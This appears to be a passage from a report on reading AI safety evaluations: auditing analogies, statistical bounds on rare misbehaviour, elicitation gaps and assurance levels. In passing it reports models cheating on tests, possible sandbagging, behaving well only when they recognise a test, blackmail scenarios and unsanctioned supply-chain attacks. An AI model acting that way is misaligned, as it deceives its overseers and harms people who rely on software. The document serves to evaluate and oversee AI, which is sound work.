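The distinction between contained and widespread effects is also useful for AI evaluations. If a broken tool affects five of 100 tasks, the evaluator can exclude those and report the rest. If a model seems to recognise that it is being tested, every result about its alignment is in doubt. Apollo's statement on Opus 4.6 was close to an auditor's disclaimer.

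ISA 705 also applies when nobody has deliberately restricted the auditor. For example, a company may appoint its auditor too late for the auditor to watch staff count the goods in the warehouse. An AI evaluator that gets the final checkpoint two days before its deadline is in a similar position, and has to reconsider its conclusion whether or not the developer is to blame.

The comparison with financial auditing fails on enforcement. The law requires many companies to publish audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to give an opinion can cause them serious trouble with regulators, lenders and investors. But Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 without an opinion from Apollo. A strict version of ISA 210 might even do harm in AI, because a developer could release its model with no outside testing after an evaluator refused. An evaluator may do more good by accepting poor terms, provided it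 doesn't call the work an audit.

Auditors also control their own opinions. They usually discuss a draft with the client, but the client has no right to approve the conclusion. By contrast, under the agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions.

The lack of accepted criteria is harder to fix. Accounting standards define what accurate accounts look like, and auditors broadly agree on what counts as enough evidence. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than financial accounts. That standard distinguishes the party responsible for what is being checked from the party that commissions the check, although one organisation can be both, as the developer usually is in AI. BABL AI audits AI systems, so it has an interest in this approach, but it acknowledges that the framework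 still needs the right content. For the risk of losing control of AI, that content would have to include settled methods, which Cotra points out do not exist. Until they do, an evaluator can follow auditors' rules for disclosing what it couldn't check, but it can't offer an auditor's level of confidence in its findings.

### Turning a vague caveat into a precise one

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Evaluators can also compare their own testing window with the standard's figure of 20 business days.

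The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state which risks an evaluation is meant to test and what kind of use it represents, since an ordinary user and a skilled attacker may get very different results from the same model. The institute favours as much openness as possible, but would let evaluators withhold dangerous details such as biological test data or successful jailbreaks. Publishing test questions could also spoil them, because developers might train later models on the answers.

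Many caveats are much less informative than this. A typical one might read:

> Time and access were limited, so readers should interpret these results with caution.

Readers can't tell from this whether the model is likely to be more or less dangerous than the results suggest. For a hypothetical test of hacking ability, a better version would be:

> The evaluator tested checkpoint B from 1 to 9 June and lost two of the seven working days to a faulty connection. The developer released a later version on 15 June, which the evaluator has not tested. The evaluator used a version of checkpoint B that does not refuse requests. It asked for the chain of thought, but the developer declined. The model had three attempts at each of 60 tasks, with up to 5 million tokens per attempt, and its success rate was still rising at that limit. Staff read every successful attempt and counted cheating as failure.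 The evaluator ran out of time to test attacks on defended networks. It did not test the public product's safeguards because another organisation was testing them. Its scores may therefore underestimate checkpoint B's hacking ability, and it cannot rule out that the model underperformed deliberately. The results do not show that the released model is below the developer's danger threshold.

This version gives the direction of the likely error, which matters more than admitting there may be one. It also identifies the gaps the developer could have filled. The evaluator can still report that checkpoint B solved particular tasks, because more time or better access wouldn't undo those successes.

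The developer may object to publishing some of these details, especially if the contract makes its own terms confidential. The evaluator should therefore get permission before testing begins, when neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The permission should cover the model version, the testing dates, the access provided and any requests the developer refused.

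## Working out what a clean result shows

Even with precise caveats, readers have to work out how much a clean result proves. If the evaluator was looking for occasional behaviour, such as cheating or sandbagging, readers should first check the number of runs. If the evaluator was measuring ability, readers should ask how much higher the score could have been.

### How many runs it takes to see rare behaviour

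Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion p of its runs. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a test with 24 runs has a 79% chance of missing it. With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5%.

Readers can also use the formula in reverse to find how common the behaviour would have to be for n clean runs to happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983.

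| Clean runs | Chance of missing a 10% behaviour | Chance of missing a 1% behaviour | Chance of missing a 0.1% behaviour | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8% | 79% | 98% | 11.7% |
| 51 | 0.5% | 60% | 95% | 5.7% |
| 300 | Almost none | 5% | 74% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | Almost none | Almost none | 5% | 0.1% |

An average rate can hide large differences between tasks. For example, o3 cheated in about 1% of attempts overall, but in 5 of 24 attempts at making code run faster. An evaluator who picked 24 attempts at random from the whole set would probably have seen no cheating. If o3's true rate on the code task was about 21%, an evaluator who ran 24 attempts at that task alone would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing none. Evaluators with few runs can therefore learn more by concentrating on tasks where the model has something to gain by cheating.

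How much a clean result should reassure readers also depends on which rates they are worried about. If a reader thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%, by Kaur's formula. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. Kaur compared eight test suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

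### METR's 51 screened transcripts

METR published the numbers needed to apply this arithmetic to its search for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It ran an automated monitor on 51 transcripts with visible reasoning, 31 from a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench and 20 from scenarios about subverting oversight. The monitor flagged seven, and METR's staff judged them all to be false alarms. With no confirmed cases in 51 runs, the upper bound is 5.7%.

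The 5.7% bound assumes the monitor would have caught every case. It caught 79% of the artificial examples METR tried it on. If it does equally well on real ones, the bound rises to 5.7 / 0.79, or 7.2%. Real sandbagging could be harder to recognise, especially as METR again found some non-standard language in the model's reasoning. Eleven of the transcripts came from the early checkpoint, and excluding them raises the bound further, to about 9%.

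METR's staff read another 30 transcripts themselves, ten from each of three scenarios in which the model could let an executive die, blackmail someone or leak information. It did none of these things. Ten clean runs still leave an upper bound of 26% on the rate of such behavior in each scenario, so they are weak evidence that the model would never do these things.

Whether a 7% bound is good enough depends on the harm. If the model had sandbagged in 7% of its runs, spread evenly over the tasks, its measured success rate would have been at most seven percentage points too low. That probably wouldn't have changed METR's conclusion, although sandbagging only on the longest tasks would have distorted the estimate more. But a model that sabotages a company's security in 7% of its runs would be extremely dangerous. METR drew no confident conclusion from this small sample and relied more on the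 model's fit with the existing trend and with other benchmarks.

### Why the bound is usually weaker than it looks

The formula assumes that each run is an independent chance to see the behaviour, but repeated attempts at one task often aren't independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. METR usually makes six attempts at each task, and for most of these tasks the last five added little information.

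Misbehaviour may depend on the task in the same way. Suppose 300 clean runs consist of six attempts at each of 50 tasks. In the worst case they count as only 50 independent runs, and the upper bound is 6% instead of 1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers count in different ways. One OpenAI result covered repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts at each. Readers can't put either number directly into the formula, and they can't calculate a bound at all when a developer reports 0% without saying how many runs it made.

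The tasks may also differ from the situations that matter. None of the 51 transcripts METR screened came from HCAST, the suite that supplied 90 of the tasks in METR's time horizon estimate. The bound therefore applies to HCAST only if the model was about as likely to sandbag on those tasks as in the screened transcripts.

Another limit is that an evaluator has to know which behaviour to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. It builds on the Good-Turing method from 1953, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 sessions include 12 kinds of failure that each appeared once, about 1.2% of further sessions should show a new kind.

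A tester who keeps recalculating an ordinary bound and stops as soon as it looks good will be falsely reassured more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues designed their bound to stay valid however often the tester checks it. They also adjust it for imperfect automated judges and for test tasks that differ from real use in a known way. An evaluator can rarely describe that difference precisely for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

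A clean result is hardest to interpret when the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of 300 runs could then have revealed misbehaviour, so the upper bound on how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test is about 10%. If it recognises every test, more runs of the same kind add nothing. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could identify METR's tasks fairly easily, so the 7.2% bound may be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

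### When a test underestimates ability

Failure is weaker evidence about ability than success is, because a model that fails may have lacked a tool or run out of tokens. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts and found that refusals and faulty tool use had affected some of its tests.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measures and what the model could do with the best prompts, scaffold, budget and further training. Nobody can measure it exactly, because nobody knows the best method. An evaluator can try several improvements and see how much the score changes, as METR did with o1-preview's scaffold.

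The token budget is the easiest part of the gap to check. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated what the time horizon would have been at each budget up to the limit of 32 million tokens, counting unfinished attempts as failures. The model kept using its tokens productively, but the gains beyond 5 million were modest, so a budget above 32 million probably wouldn't have raised the time horizon much.

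The shape of such a curve depends on the scale used for the budget, so it helps to check which one the evaluator chose. In its hacking tests, UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. On an ordinary scale, that curve seems to level off, even though the next doubling would bring as much improvement as the last. On a scale where each step is a doubling, it is a straight line.

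The token budget a model needs depends on the task, so METR's 5 million is not a general rule. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours, at an 80% success rate. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance plateaued within its usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

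UK AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. An evaluator who gave a late-2026 model a limit of 5 million tokens, because that was nearly enough for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could badly underestimate the newer model. Longer tasks also need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, which are often the ones closest to a danger threshold.

A test that uses little compute can still show whether a new model is better than the last one. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs limited to 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, although the full evaluation ran each of 107 tasks five times with up to 50 million tokens per run. But it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would be able to solve. An evaluator with little time might therefore establish that a model has improved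 without finding out whether it can now do something dangerous.

### How much margin is enough

Because the elicitation gap is uncertain, a score is reassuring only if it is well below the danger threshold. METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying, so 20 hours can serve as a cautious threshold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a seventh of that. Better elicitation would have had to more than triple even the top of the estimate's range, almost 6 hours, to reach the threshold.

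METR also calculated a much more generous estimate by counting cheating as success and leaving out the seven faulty tasks. That gave 5 hours 15 minutes, with a range of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR thought this was still far from concerning, and it is unlikely that every assumption was wrong in the same direction. But the top of this range is only 13% below 20 hours, which leaves almost no margin for the gains a better scaffold might bring.

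Such margins don't last long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The main estimate for Opus 4.6 was below 20 hours, but its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure above 16 hours. A test with that limit can't show that a strong model is safely below 20 hours. If an estimate's range includes the threshold, or the tests can't reliably measure that high, the result is inconclusive even if the evaluator found nothing alarming. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were also inconclusive, but because they depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating.

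### Do looser terms find more?

In theory, better access can provide more evidence than a very large number of extra runs. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testers using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to reduce the odds as much, if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. The campaign's success rates are invented, but access to a model's reasoning or the design of its safeguards could help testers build attacks that better distinguish unsafe models from safe ones.

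Tight limits on elicitation and token budget clearly can hide a model's ability. The best real evidence comes from comparisons that change one condition and keep the model the same. The o1-preview result is close to this, since the main change was METR's scaffold. UK AISI's token budget experiments are cleaner. In them, one recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

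Later re-tests are harder to interpret. In January, METR (2026) published new time horizon estimates for 14 models, using different software to run the tasks and increasing their number from 170 to 228. The table shows some of the changes. METR had first measured GPT-5 and o3 before their release.

| Model | First estimate in minutes (95% range) | New estimate in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
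| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | +11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | −57% |

The new figures for GPT-5 and o3 are much higher, but both are within the original ranges. GPT-5's new figure, just over three and a half hours, is also still far below 20 hours, so METR had no reason to change its conclusion about GPT-5.

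METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance, so it would also be wrong to credit the increases to looser terms. When METR ran o3 on the original tasks with the new software, the estimate fell from 94 to 78 minutes. The new software seems to have brought out slightly less of o3's ability, but someone who saw only the overall rise to 121 minutes might have concluded that it brought out more.

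Technical settings can also mislead. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources given to the test environment can change a model's score by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. If an evaluator re-tests a model after release with more computing resources, a higher score may be due to those resources rather than the extra time.

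Deeper access has coincided with more worrying findings. In November 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to pose a takeover risk over the next six months. A few months later, its *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that agents inside four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access for that work as unprecedented. But METR was also studying newer models and asking a different question. Starting a small rogue deployment is much easier than surviving outside human control, and METR might have reached the same conclusion about those models with less access.

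New test methods can have a similar effect. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks target software that other people rely on. The institute found this with a new evaluation, and an evaluator with a long window but only older tests might have missed it.

The models that get a second test are not a random sample either. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. Evaluators also have more reason to retest a model that worried them. A fair experiment would give the same checkpoint to two equally skilled teams, one with a week and ordinary API access, the other with a month and deep access. None of the comparisons above does this, so they can't show how much an extra week or deeper access would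 typically reveal.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. Most of the audits it suggests involve much more than a test before release. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
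|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, company statements, some non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper model access, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
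| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and company processes, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, undisclosed large training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody knows about | Several million dollars a year |

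In January 2026, the paper considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in it. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was closest to AAL-1, given its length and reliance on developer assurances. METR's embedded work at Anthropic has more in common with AAL-2.

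The assurance levels describe how confident an auditor can be, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. At any level, the chance of missing rare behaviour still depends on how many runs the auditor watches. An auditor who has full access to a company but watches only 24 runs has a 79% chance of missing something that happens in 1% of runs.

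Deeper access can help by supplying far more runs. If an auditor screened 100,000 independent records of real internal use with a monitor that catches 79% of cases and found none, the upper bound on the rate would be about 0.004%. Those records would also give the model fewer signs of a test.

The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain from greater demand for audits. Its account of what a short audit can miss is still convincing, because it matches the limits these evaluators report in their own work. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and treat a finding as expired when those conditions change.

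### A checklist for readers

1. Find the number of independent chances to see the behaviour and divide 3 by it. If the evaluator repeated a few tasks many times, use the number of tasks as a cautious figure.
2. Divide the result by the share of known cases that the monitor or reviewers caught in trials. If the report doesn't give this share, treat the bound as a best case.
3. Look for how often the model recognised the test. If it usually did, don't apply the bound to ordinary use.
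4. For ability, check whether the score was still rising at the largest budget and whether the evaluator tried to improve the scaffold. A score that was still rising is a minimum.
5. Compare the top of the range with the danger threshold, and make sure the tests can measure that high.
6. Check that the version, tools and safeguards match the product people will use, and whether the developer has changed any of them since.
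7. Mark each step that depends on a developer assurance or redacted evidence, and ask whether the conclusion would hold without it.
8. List the risks that no outsider tested, and don't count the clean result as evidence about any of them.
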